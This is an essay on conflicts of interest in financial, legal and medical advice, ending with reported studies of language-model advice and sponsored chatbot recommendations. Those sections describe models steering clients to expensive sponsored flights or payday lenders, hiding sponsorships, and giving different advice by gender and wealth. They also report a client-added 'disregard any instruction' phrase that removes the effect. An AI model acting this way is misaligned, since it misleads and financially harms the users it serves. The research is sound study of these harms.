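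Commissions can still do harm. Linnainmaa and colleagues say that conflicts of interest may be decisive for other advisors, and that firms with bad incentives may hire people who sincerely believe in expensive products. They doubt that this happened at the two firms they studied, where the advisors were more like franchisees than employees. But those advisors survived only if they could attract enough clients and live on the commissions. Someone who believed in index funds, many of which pay the seller little or nothing, would have found that harder. A market can therefore fill with advisors who sincerely believe in products that pay high commissions, even if no firm selects them for that belief.

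This also suggests how the Canadian findings fit with the American ones. A fiduciary duty can quickly change the behaviour of a broker who knows that L is better and sells H anyway. It can affect an advisor who sincerely believes H is better only by making him examine the evidence, or by changing who can make a living from advice. An AI advisor could have a similar fault. If its training favoured expensive funds, it would recommend them without earning anything, and a search for hidden commissions would not detect the bias.

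### Britain's ban on commissions

Since 31 December 2012, British firms that advise ordinary clients on investments have had to charge a fee that the client agrees to, and they cannot take commission from the product company on new sales. The client can have the fee deducted from her investment instead of paying it up front, but the product company no longer decides how much the advisor earns. The same reform raised the qualifications that advisors need.

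In a 2014 review for the regulator, the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions, and that product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions. Some clients paid more for advice. The shift in sales would be expected if commissions had been distorting recommendations, although the new qualifications and the rise of online investment platforms may also have contributed.

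Even when commissions are banned, a fee can give the advisor a stake in the client's choice. Some firms advised clients on whether to leave a company pension and charged only those who decided to leave. The regulator banned most of these charges in 2020, nearly eight years after it banned commissions.

The dispute is about people who no longer get advice. The number of British advisors fell by roughly a quarter in the year before the ban took effect, and several large banks stopped advising customers with modest savings. Europe Economics nevertheless found little evidence that advice had become much harder to get, and most advisors said they could take on more clients. But a review by the Treasury and the regulator concluded in 2016 that mainly the better off could afford full advice. Fewer than one in ten British adults now takes regulated financial advice in a given year.

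A client with £10,000 may refuse to pay £500 for advice but accept "free" advice that costs her £500 in commission. Supporters of the ban can say that she was never willing to pay the real price, while opponents can say that she was better off with biased advice than with none, as clients were in Robertson's version of the coin-jar experiment.

The evidence on investment advice is mixed. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that Canadian advisors led their clients to take more risk, which raised the clients' expected returns. But fees of more than 2% a year take away much of that benefit. Boehm modelled a ban that leaves retirees to choose without advice. They avoid distorted recommendations, but some choose badly on their own, and annuities become more expensive because a larger share of buyers expect to live a long time. In the model, these two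 effects roughly cancel out the gain.

That result depends on what people do when they lose their advisor. Those who leave their savings in a bank account for thirty years could easily lose more than a commission would have cost them, while those whose employer puts them into a cheap, diversified pension fund by default may lose nothing. British regulators have since tried to reach people without an advisor by creating "targeted support", which lets a firm suggest a product to a group of customers in similar circumstances without giving each one full individual advice.

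The European Union has decided against banning commissions. The European Commission considered a general ban, but in May 2023 it proposed only to ban commissions on sales made without advice. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states dropped even that narrower ban from the deal they reached in December 2025. Firms can keep their commissions if they disclose them and meet tighter tests of whether the payments benefit the client. Member states can still set stricter rules, and the Netherlands has its own ban.

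### Testing whether a language model's advice fits the client

Many people who do not pay for an advisor now ask a chatbot. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in Britain and the United States report using language models for financial guidance.

The SEC's fiduciary duty already covers registered robo-advisors, which give investment advice automatically, and human advisors who rely on an AI model. A lawyer writing in Law360 (2026) warns that such a model might favour the firm's revenue or particular trading partners. The firm has to look for these conflicts, which may show up only when it tests the model's output, and then eliminate or disclose them. Disclosing only that the firm "may use AI" is unlikely to be enough if the model plays a material part in its work. In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for conflicts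 in such technology.

A model is easier to test than a person, because a regulator cannot ask a broker to advise the same client a thousand times with small changes to her age or income. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings, debts, risk tolerance and other characteristics varied almost independently of each other. Each model received a client's profile and divided her money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

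Ross and Lo did not try to say what the right portfolio was, since reasonable advisors disagree. They asked how many of the client's circumstances affected the answer. For each type of investment, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's allocation from the client's profile, and worked out what share *s* of the prediction came from each characteristic. They then added up the squares of the shares:

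concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

The concentration is the sum of the squared fractions that each client characteristic contributes to the prediction. It is 0.1 if ten characteristics contribute equally (10 × 0.1²) and 1 if only one matters. For the amount that GPT-4o put into shares, it was 0.78, and the client's own description of her risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the prediction. Clients who called themselves aggressive got shares and those who called themselves conservative got bonds, while income had little effect.

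Ross and Lo consider it unsuitable for an advisor to rely only on a client's willingness to take risks, because legal standards also require the advisor to assess her ability to bear a loss. Suppose a 70-year-old with little saved calls herself an aggressive investor after a good year in the stock market. An advisor who puts nearly all her savings into shares has followed her stated preference, but a fall in the market could leave her unable to pay her rent.

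The newer GPT-5.4 relied less on that one answer, which accounted for 55% of the prediction for shares. For cash and savings, the most important factor was how much ready money the client had. Yet GPT-5.4's portfolios were more alike than GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 (no overlap between two clients' portfolios) to 1 (identical portfolios), GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 and GPT-4o averaged 0.26. Making the models search the web before answering spread the money over more types of investment, but it also made different clients' portfolios more alike in the three newer models. For GPT-4o, it sharply reduced the concentration for cash and raised it for shares.

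The measure cleverly turns part of a suitability rule into a number, but a low concentration does not show that advice is suitable. A model that gave as much weight to marital status as to age would score well. A high concentration can also be harmless. How much GPT-4o put into tax-advantaged accounts depended mostly on whether the client was saving for education, which is sensible because one of the two such accounts on offer was a college savings plan. Real clients' characteristics are also more correlated than those of the invented clients, so a client's stated risk tolerance may partly indicate her age and wealth.

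Human advisors are a low standard for comparison. Foerster and colleagues found that the Canadian advisors put clients into similar portfolios regardless of their risk preferences and stage of life. An advisor's own portfolio predicted his client's well, even after allowing for the client's characteristics. A model that responds to how much risk the client wants is better than these advisors in at least that respect.

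Choukhmane and colleagues tested the content of the advice more directly. They asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about their finances, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen if people followed its advice throughout their lives. In the simulations, most people moved closer to what standard economic theory recommends. Nearly all had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and they held diversified funds instead of individual shares or cryptocurrency. Newer and competing models gave similar results.

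The advice was weaker on details. It called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss even when people had enough savings to avoid them, and it let portfolios drift as markets moved. It also recommended more shares to men than to women. About two-thirds of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared even when messages were identical except for the stated gender, which is hard to reconcile with any suitability rule.

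The model gave better advice about spending when a more detailed message set out the person's finances and asked it to act in her best interest. Most people do not write such messages. A human advisor with a duty of care has to ask for missing facts, but the model in this study had to answer from what the client mentioned.

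## Payment by results: contingent and performance fees

If advisors can't take commissions, they can instead be paid a share of what the client gains. US lawyers can usually charge this way, US investment advisors can do so mainly with wealthier clients, and the medical profession tells doctors not to.

### The lawyer's third

The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* contains Model Rule 1.5, a template for state rules on legal fees. It allows a contingent fee, which depends on the outcome of the case, if the client signs a written agreement. The agreement must state the lawyer's percentage in the event of settlement, trial or appeal, and whether expenses are deducted before or after the fee is calculated. If a client wins $90,000 and the expenses are $15,000, a one-third fee is $25,000 if expenses are deducted before it is calculated and $30,000 if they are deducted after.

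A contingent fee lets someone with no savings bring a lawsuit, and the lawyer bears much of the risk of losing. But Rule 1.5 forbids such fees for defending a criminal case, and in family cases if the fee depends on obtaining a divorce or on the amount of alimony, support or property the client gets. The rule doesn't include reasons, but the usual explanation for the divorce ban is that the lawyer would lose the fee if the couple reconciled.

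One explanation for the ban on contingent fees in criminal cases is that they can bias a lawyer's advice about plea bargains. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of acquittal and faces ten years in prison if convicted, and the prosecutor offers one year in return for a guilty plea. Most defendants would want to accept. A lawyer whose fee depends on an acquittal earns nothing from a plea, so he has a reason to recommend a trial. Like a commission, the fee gives him a stake in which option the client chooses.

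### When the lawyer wants to settle and the client should not

Paying a lawyer a share of the damages can also distort his advice in an ordinary civil case. Suppose the other side offers $60,000, a trial would bring in $90,000 on average, and the lawyer takes a third of either sum. A trial would take $20,000 worth of his time. He would therefore be $10,000 better off settling, even though the client would receive $20,000 more on average from a trial.

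| | Settle | Go to trial (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Client's two-thirds | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Lawyer's third | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of the lawyer's time | $0 | $20,000 |
| What the lawyer has left | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The client does better at trial by $20,000, and the lawyer does better by settling by $10,000. To see when this happens in general, call the offer *S*, the average value of a trial *T*, the lawyer's share *a*, and the cost of his time *c*. The client gains from a trial if *T* is more than *S*. The lawyer gains only if *aT* − *c* is more than *aS*, which means that *T* − *S* must be more than *c*/*a*. They therefore disagree whenever

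0 < *T* − *S* < *c*/*a*

Here *c*/*a* is $20,000 divided by one-third, or $60,000. The lawyer would rather settle for $60,000 than try any case worth less than $120,000.

Under a contingent fee, either the lawyer or the client may prefer the wasteful choice. In the example, a trial adds $30,000 to the damages and takes $20,000 of the lawyer's time, so the lawyer and client together gain $10,000 from it. If a trial added only $15,000, it would cost more than it brought in, but the client would still want one because she pays for none of the time. An hourly fee creates the opposite problem, because a lawyer who charges $20,000 for a trial may recommend one that adds only $5,000 to the damages.

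A higher percentage for cases that go to trial can bring the lawyer's interests closer to the client's. In the example, a 45% fee would leave the lawyer $20,500 after the cost of the trial, slightly more than he would get from settling, and the client would get $49,500 instead of $40,000. But the right percentage depends on the cost of the trial, which the client does not know. If the trial took only $2,000 of the lawyer's time, the same 45% would make him prefer a trial worth $50,000 to the offer of $60,000.

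### The client's right to decide

Model Rule 1.2 requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decision on whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides whether to plead guilty, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

This rule makes sense partly because her best choice depends on more than the average outcome. A trial worth $90,000 on average might offer a 60% chance of $150,000 and a 40% chance of nothing. After the fee, her choice would be between a certain $40,000 and a 60% chance of $100,000. Someone with medical bills due next month could sensibly take the $40,000, and only she knows how badly she needs the money.

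The client's right to decide whether to settle protects her much less from her lawyer's stake, because her estimate of what a trial is worth probably comes from him. If he tells her that the case is worth $55,000, she will accept a $60,000 settlement and feel that she chose freely. He may believe his own estimate, since juries are unpredictable and a lawyer who would rather not spend months preparing for trial can easily persuade himself that the case is weaker than it is.

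### Conflicts that a client can waive, and conflicts she cannot

Lawyers' rules on consent are stricter than those for investment advisors. Model Rule 1.0 defines informed consent as agreement to a course of action after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonable alternatives. Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if there is a significant risk that his own interests, or his duties to someone else, will materially limit his work for the client. He may then act for her only if he meets four conditions:

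- He reasonably believes that he can still represent every affected client competently and diligently.
- No law forbids it.
- He is not representing one client in a claim against another in the same case.
- Each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Under this rule, the client can agree aloud and the lawyer can promptly send her a letter recording her consent, so she does not have to sign anything. According to the rule's official comment, the writing impresses on clients how serious the decision is and helps avoid later disputes.

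Consent cannot make up for failing any of the other conditions. A client cannot waive a conflict so serious that no reasonable lawyer would expect to do the job properly, however well she understands it. This rule seems wise given the coin-jar experiments, where clients who knew about the conflict still did badly. Its weak point is that the lawyer with the conflict is the first to judge how serious it is, although a court can later disagree and remove him from the case.

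Rule 1.8 bars a lawyer from acquiring the book or film rights to a client's story before her case is over, because the defence that makes the best story may not be the best one for her. It also bars him from drafting a will in which an unrelated client leaves him a substantial gift. If he wants to do business with a client, the terms must be fair, he must advise her in writing to consult another lawyer and give her time to do so, and she must sign her consent. The chance to consult someone else probably protects her more than the signature does. In the dice experiments by Sah and colleagues, clients often gave in to an advisor who was watching, and many changed their minds once he had left.

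Rule 1.8 also bars a lawyer from owning part of a client's lawsuit but makes an exception for reasonable contingent fees in civil cases. The signed fee agreement covers how the fee is calculated, and Rule 1.5 does not require it to explain that the fee may give the lawyer a reason to settle too early. However, under a comment in the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *In re Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct, Rule 1.5* (2016), a lawyer should offer other ways to pay and explain their implications if a contingent fee may not be in the client's best interest. For example, an insurer might be ready to pay $60,000 after a few letters. A one-third fee would be $20,000 for a few hours' work, and an hourly fee would cost the client much less.

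### Do contingent fees lead to weak cases and delay?

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2003) argued in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* that contingent fees keep weak claims out of the courts, though critics have long blamed the fees for bringing them in. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns as much from a hopeless case as from a strong one. But if his fee is a third of the winnings, he can expect only $1,500 from a case with a 5% chance of winning $90,000, so he will turn it down if it needs $20,000 of his time.

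Helland and Tabarrok compared medical malpractice claims in states that limited contingent fees with claims in states that did not, and claims in Florida before and after it introduced a limit. With limits in place, claimants dropped more cases and the remaining cases took longer to settle. Helland and Tabarrok interpreted the dropped cases as weak ones that lawyers on full contingent fees would not have accepted.

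Both findings have another possible explanation. Cutting a lawyer's share from a third to a fifth raises *c*/*a* in the settlement example from $60,000 to $100,000, so he may drop a sound case because it no longer pays him to continue. Quick settlements are also what we would expect if lawyers settle too early. The study is good evidence against the claim that contingent fees clog the courts, but it does not show that clients got the right amount.

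A 1985 study by Herbert Kritzer and colleagues found that lawyers on contingent fees spent less time on small cases than lawyers who charged by the hour, but it found no such shortfall in large cases. This fits the settlement example, since an extra day's work on a small case is less likely to bring in three times its cost.

More recently, Helland and three colleagues (2017) analysed the statements that New York City lawyers must file when a contingent-fee case ends. The fee was almost always a third of the net recovery, the most the law allowed, so lawyers there rarely offered a lower percentage for an easy settlement. Settled cases and those that went to court brought in almost the same amount on average. The two groups may have contained quite different cases, so the similar averages may not mean that clients lose little by settling.

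### When a share of the gain makes honesty pay

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked which ways of paying an expert make honesty his best strategy. In their model, the client does not know what her options are worth. The expert recommends one of them and predicts how it will turn out. She follows the recommendation, sees the outcome, and pays him by a formula based only on his prediction and the outcome. She never learns what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

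Paying the expert for an accurate prediction is a mistake, because it can reward him for recommending a worse option whose outcome is easier to predict. A standard formula for scoring predictions, the Brier score, gives him twice the probability he assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all his probabilities. Suppose one treatment has a 50% chance of curing a patient and otherwise leaves her disabled, while another is certain to leave her disabled. An honest prediction scores 2 × 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 for the first treatment and 2 × 1 − 1² = 1 for the second. A doctor paid by this score would therefore earn more by recommending the treatment that is certain to fail.

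Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the formulas that avoid this problem all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's gain. The simplest is a fixed percentage. A slightly more complicated one also rewards him for predicting the average gain correctly. Suppose again that fund A earns a client $1,000 on average and fund B earns her $900. The expert forecasts a gain of *m*, the client actually gains *y*, and he receives

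pay = (*m*/10,000) × *y* − *m*²/20,000

A higher forecast gives the advisor a larger share of the client's gain, but each additional percentage point costs him more than the last. He does best to raise his forecast until the cost of the next point equals what he expects it to be worth.

| Recommendation | Forecast | Expert's average pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 (honest) | $50.00 |
| A | $1,200 | $48.00 |
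| A | $800 | $48.00 |
| B | $900 (honest) | $40.50 |
| B | $1,000 | $40.00 |

Under such a formula, the advisor earns the most by recommending the better fund and forecasting its gain honestly. But no such formula can also reward him for being honest about anything else, such as the chance of a heavy loss. If it did, he would sometimes recommend an option because that feature was easy to predict. This seriously limits informed consent, because a client deciding whether to go to trial needs to know how likely she is to end up with nothing. If her lawyer is paid a share of the damages and wants the same decision as she does, his fee gives him no reason to hide that chance from her, but it doesn't reward him for estimating it carefully.

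Other researchers have found ways around the limit. In a scheme by Chen, Kash and colleagues, the client sometimes picks an option at random, so that she can test predictions about all of them. She must divide the expert's score by the probability of the option she picked, so a 1% chance multiplies the score by 100. She must also be willing to take a bad option sometimes, which few patients would accept. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes two or more experts compete, so that one gains only what another loses, and proves that the client then gets the best option.

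### What the proof assumes

*Decision Scoring Rules* assumes that the expert has no interest in the client's decision beyond his fee. Suppose he takes 10% of her gain but also earns a $50 commission on fund B. He then makes $100 if she chooses A and $140, including the commission, if she chooses B. She would have to offer him more than half of her gain to outweigh the commission. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) showed that if the expert has a private interest in the decision, no payment scheme can guarantee that he reports truthfully. The client can limit the manipulation by spending more or by letting the advice influence her less.

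The model also assumes that the expert's advice costs him nothing to produce. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, dropped this assumption and let him decide how much to investigate at his own expense. An expert with a share *a* of the gain then treats a cost *c* as if it were *c*/*a*, the same quantity as in the settlement example. A lawyer with a third of the damages treats each $1,000 of work as if it cost $3,000.

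A bigger share makes the expert work harder but leaves the client with less. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for the share that minimizes the client's worst possible loss when she has no idea what the work will cost the expert. If good advice would be worth $90,000 to her and she offers a third, she could lose in two ways. If the expert could have produced the advice for nothing, she has paid him $30,000 more than she needed to. If it would have cost him slightly more than $30,000, he won't do the work, and she misses a net gain of almost $60,000. With a half share, she can lose at most $45,000 in either case, and no other contract has a smaller worst-case loss. This does not mean that lawyers should charge half, because a client who knows that her case will be cheap to run can safely offer much less.

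In both models, the expert can affect the result only by investigating and recommending, and cannot change how it is measured. A developer would have to check that assumption before rewarding a language model for results. Finally, the expert must share in the client's losses as well as her gains. A plaintiff's recovery rarely falls below zero, so a lawyer's one-third share usually meets this condition. US law treats investment advisors differently mainly because investors can lose money.

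### Sharing gains without sharing losses

Performance fees in the 1930s typically paid an investment advisor extra for good results and deducted nothing for bad ones. Suppose an advisor manages $1 million, takes 20% of any gain, and can choose between two portfolios.

| | Steady portfolio | Risky portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Gain of $50,000 | Gain of $300,000 or loss of $240,000, with equal chances |
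| Average result before the fee | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Average fee | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Client's average gain after the fee | $40,000 | $0 |

The risky portfolio triples the advisor's average fee and eliminates the client's average gain. According to Registered Funds Alert (2019), a law firm's newsletter, Congress banned performance fees to discourage advisors from taking "unnecessary risks" of this kind. The ban, in section 205 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 (U.S. Code, *Investment advisory contracts*), forbids registered advisors to charge a share of a client's investment gains, with several exceptions.

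In 1970 Congress allowed fulcrum fees for mutual funds and for most clients investing more than $1 million. The advisor earns a basic fee if the portfolio matches a suitable index, and the fee rises or falls in proportion to the difference if it does not. Suppose the basic fee is $10,000, the index gains 5%, and the fee changes by 2% of the difference. The steady portfolio then earns him $10,000. The risky one earns him either $15,000 or $4,200, an average of $9,600, so he no longer has a reason to prefer it. He could still raise his average fee by holding riskier shares than those in the index, since riskier shares tend to earn more in the long run.

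Most funds charge a percentage of the money they manage instead of a performance fee. This gives the advisor a small share of both gains and losses. At 1% a year, an advisor who adds $50,000 to a client's account earns an extra $500 that year. By the rule from the settlement example, the advisor would recover $1,000 spent on research within the year only if it added $100,000 to the account. He may do the research anyway for fear of losing the client.

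The third route lets an advisor charge wealthier clients a one-sided share of the gains. Since June 2026, a client has qualified if she has at least $1.4 million with the advisor or a net worth of more than $2.7 million, according to White & Case's *SEC raises "qualified client" thresholds for Advisers Act Rule 205-3* (2026). The SEC's *Exemption To Allow Investment Advisers To Charge Fees* (1998) explains that wealth, financial knowledge and experience make such clients less dependent on the ban. Yet the same document dropped a requirement that the advisor reasonably believe the client understands the fee and its risks. The advisor must still disclose them, but the main test is the client's wealth, which she may have inherited without learning anything about investing.

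The SEC also admitted in 1998 that there were "no definitive answers" in the arguments about performance fees. Supporters told it that the fees align the advisor's goals with the client's. Opponents worried about risk, and that advisors might favour the clients who pay on performance. For example, an advisor with two clients and one good investment would earn more by giving it to the client who pays him 20% of the gain. The SEC asked for data on the costs and benefits, but none of the 22 letters it received provided any.

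*Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2003) compared the small number of US mutual funds with fulcrum fees to other funds. The managers with fulcrum fees picked investments better, and their funds had lower expenses. They also took more risk, and increased it after a period of poor performance. So even a fee that falls with bad results did not stop managers from taking more risk to catch up. Skilled managers may be more willing to accept such a fee, in which case the fee did not cause the better results.

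Hedge funds usually charge about 20% of gains but don't refund any losses, so investors as a group can pay much more than 20% of their combined gains. If one fund gains $300,000 and another loses $200,000, their investors have together gained $100,000 before fees, but the first fund takes $60,000, or 60% of the combined gain. Itzhak Ben-David, Justin Birru and Andrea Rossi (2020) found that over 22 years, performance fees took about half of hedge-fund investors' total gains, although the average contractual rate was about 20%. Many contracts require managers to recover past losses before charging the fee again, but a manager with large losses can close the fund instead.

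The SEC's *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026), a rule it proposed on 30 September, would extend performance fees to regulated funds, including mutual funds, and to all "accredited investors". That group includes people with a net worth of more than $1 million, not counting their home. Green (2026) reports in *SEC quorum rule could fast-track RIA performance fee proposal* that advisors to regulated funds could take up to 20% of net gains. The SEC (2026) expects the rule to give ordinary investors access to investments that hedge funds and private equity funds now offer mainly to the rich. It also says the changes would align advisors' incentives with their clients'. This is true of effort, but a one-sided fee, which rewards gains without penalizing losses, doesn't align incentives on risk.

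### When the advisor can influence the measure

A lawyer on a contingent fee argues for the largest possible award, but a judge or jury decides the amount. The court relies on a witness's evidence to make that decision, so an expert who earns $50,000 if the plaintiff wins can increase his chance of payment by sounding more certain. According to the official comment on Model Rule 3.4, most states forbid paying an expert witness a contingent fee, and forbid paying any fee to a witness for testifying about events he saw.

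The American Association of Neurological Surgeons applies the same reasoning to a doctor whose patient is claiming compensation. Its *Position Statement on Contingent Physician Fees* (2001), which adopts an earlier statement by the American Medical Association (AMA), warns that a doctor whose fee depends on the claim may become "less of a healer and more of an advocate". It also condemns fees that depend on a treatment's success, saying they imply a guarantee and give patients false hope. The AMA's *Fees for Medical Services* (2022) keeps the ban on contingent fees without giving a reason, but allows a fee to reflect the quality of the doctor's performance.

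The worry that a contingent fee implies a guarantee of success is not very convincing. Most clients don't conclude that they are bound to win because a lawyer offers to work for "no win, no fee", and a surgeon who stakes his fee on an operation gives the patient useful information about his confidence in it. In *Just What the Patient Ordered* (2001), David Hyman and Charles Silver call the ban on fees for successful treatment "wholly indefensible". The AMA added the ban only in 1994, to a rule that already required fees to reflect the value of the service to the patient. Hyman and Silver point out that a fee for results reflects that value.

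A better argument for the ban is that a doctor can improve his results by choosing his patients. Suppose a surgeon earns $30,000 if an operation succeeds and nothing if it fails, and each operation costs him $20,000. A healthy patient with a 95% chance of success brings in $28,500 on average, while a frail one with a 60% chance brings in $18,000, which is less than the operation costs. He will turn the frail patient away, even if the operation is her best hope. Lawyers turn away weak cases for the same reason, but weak claims often ought to fail, whereas a frail patient still needs treatment.

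David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgeons and hospitals, providers responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, and overall results got worse, especially for the sickest. The surgeons had only their reputations at stake, so a fee that depended on the death rate might have had a stronger effect.

Fund managers can influence the measure more directly when they hold assets with no market price, such as shares in a private company. A manager who values such a company at $12 million instead of $10 million adds $400,000 to a 20% performance fee before anyone has offered to buy it. Section 205 already guards against this in its exception for business development companies, funds that invest mainly in smaller private firms. Their advisors may take up to 20% of the gains on investments the funds have sold, after subtracting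 all losses, including those on investments the funds still hold. The SEC's 2026 proposal lists a similar limit, but only as an alternative it considered.

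## Sponsored recommendations in AI chatbots

A company that offers a chatbot can also have a stake in the client's choice, for example when an airline or a drug maker pays the company to promote a product. In 2026, several research groups tested whether a sponsor can change a chatbot's advice and whether clients notice.

### Where the ads appear

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2025 Google put ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly bringing in revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million.

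When OpenAI announced the test, it said that labeled ads would appear below ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them. It also ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics, and gave health, mental health and politics as examples, but did not mention finance.

The promise about answers matters most. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) uses the term "generative advertisements" for answers that a model writes from both the user's question and a sponsor's information. If an answer about knee pain itself recommends a sponsor's running shoes, the client cannot separate the advice from the ad. A labelled box for the shoes below the answer is not a generative advertisement, because the answer would be the same without it.

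### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, identified seven ways in which a chatbot could put a sponsor ahead of the client:

1. It recommends an expensive sponsored product when a cheaper one is just as good.
2. It interrupts a purchase to suggest a sponsor's alternative.
3. It describes the sponsored product with lies or flattery.
4. It does not mention that a recommendation is sponsored.
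5. It leaves out a flaw in the sponsored product.
6. It sends the client to a paid service for a task it could have done itself.
7. It recommends a sponsored service that is likely to harm her.

The list draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people cooperating in a conversation try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Each of its seven items breaks at least one of those rules. Some may also break US law, which forbids deceptive advertising. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint against the website LendEDU over rankings that looked objective but depended on what companies paid.

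Wu and colleagues tested models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The deployer's system prompt named some partner airlines and asked the model to favour their flights but did not require it to. A client asked for help choosing between two flights, and the partner's flight cost nearly twice as much. Details in her message, such as her job, suggested whether she was well off. The researchers ran each combination of model, client and reasoning setting 100 times, and picked the partner airlines at random so that a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

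Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives results for five of the newer models. Its last column comes from a second test, in which the client had already chosen a flight and the model brought up a partner's flight anyway.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when it brought up a partner's flight |
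|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often of the five models, but when it did mention a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A regulator who tested only for disclosure would rank these models very differently from one who tested only their recommendations.

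On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of well-off clients and 49% of poorer ones. Letting a model reason before it answered widened this gap, mainly because it then recommended the expensive flight to well-off clients more often. The two flights were otherwise comparable, so these clients gained nothing by paying more, though one could partly defend the gap on the grounds that $700 matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner.

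### Does the size of the commission matter?

In a follow-up test, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the client had and what commission the site would earn. They then described each model's choices with an equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* − *β* × (extra price ÷ client's wealth) + *γ* × commission

The log-odds are 0 when the model is equally likely to recommend either flight, and rise as it becomes more likely to recommend the sponsored one. *α* is the model's baseline leaning, *β* is the weight it gives to the client's expense, and *γ* is the weight it gives to the company's income. The client's wealth affected most models' recommendations, but the effect of the commission was much less consistent.

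Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and published the raw rates. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Client has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Multiplying the commission by twenty made almost no difference. The model seems to have followed the request to favour partners without calculating what the site would gain. If other models behave the same way, capping commissions would do little to protect clients if the request stayed in the prompt.

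Some models recommended flights that the client could not afford. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when she had only enough money for the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when she could afford neither.

Wu and colleagues also tried changing the instruction. Two rewordings with the same meaning had no significant effect. Telling the models to consider only the client's interest helped with many of them, but it backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A well-meaning deployer therefore can't assume that adding such an instruction will work.

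### Leaving out the sponsor

In the second test, the client asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a partner. Every model suggested a partner's more expensive flight at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Grok also described the partner's flight more favourably in about 95% of its replies. Since the researchers had assigned sponsorship at random, an impartial assistant should have favoured the partner's flight in its descriptions at most half the time.

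Wu and colleagues found no model misstating a price, a flight time or a stopover. In replies that mentioned the partner's flight, the models on average left out the price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Leaving out the sponsorship would matter less if the booking site printed its own "sponsored" label beside the flight.

The percentages are uncertain because a language model, GPT-4o, classified each reply by whether it disclosed the sponsorship. Maier and colleagues used three models to classify the same 1,000 replies from a new set of chatbots. One model classified 5% of the replies as concealing the sponsorship, while the other two put the figure at 33% and 34%. The models' estimates of how often the chatbots had recommended the sponsored flight in the first test also varied, from 47% to 71%.

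### Homework help and payday loans

Wu and colleagues ran two further tests on sponsored services. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study websites. All the models tried to solve the problem, so none withheld help to send the student to a sponsor. Several also advertised the websites. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of its replies, and GPT-5.1 never did.

The other test involved payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, often to people who cannot borrow elsewhere. A client in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt included an instruction to promote the lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", which gave the model an easy reason not to. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of trials. The other nine models did so in at least 60%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next did so every time when they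 answered with little or no reasoning. Recommending a payday lender to this client would be hard to defend even under a suitability rule.

### An instruction is different from training

In all of these tests, as in Erlei and Meub's expert market, the stake came from an instruction rather than a training reward. The results show how readily models trained to be helpful will serve a deployer with something to sell.

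A deployer can remove this kind of stake by deleting the sentence about partner airlines, whereas a model trained to favour those airlines would need retraining. Wu and colleagues mention training as another way to make a model promote sponsors but did not test it.

### A request that removes the effect

Maier and colleagues reran the flight test on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700. They then added one short request to the client's message to see whether she could protect herself. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

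| What the client added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
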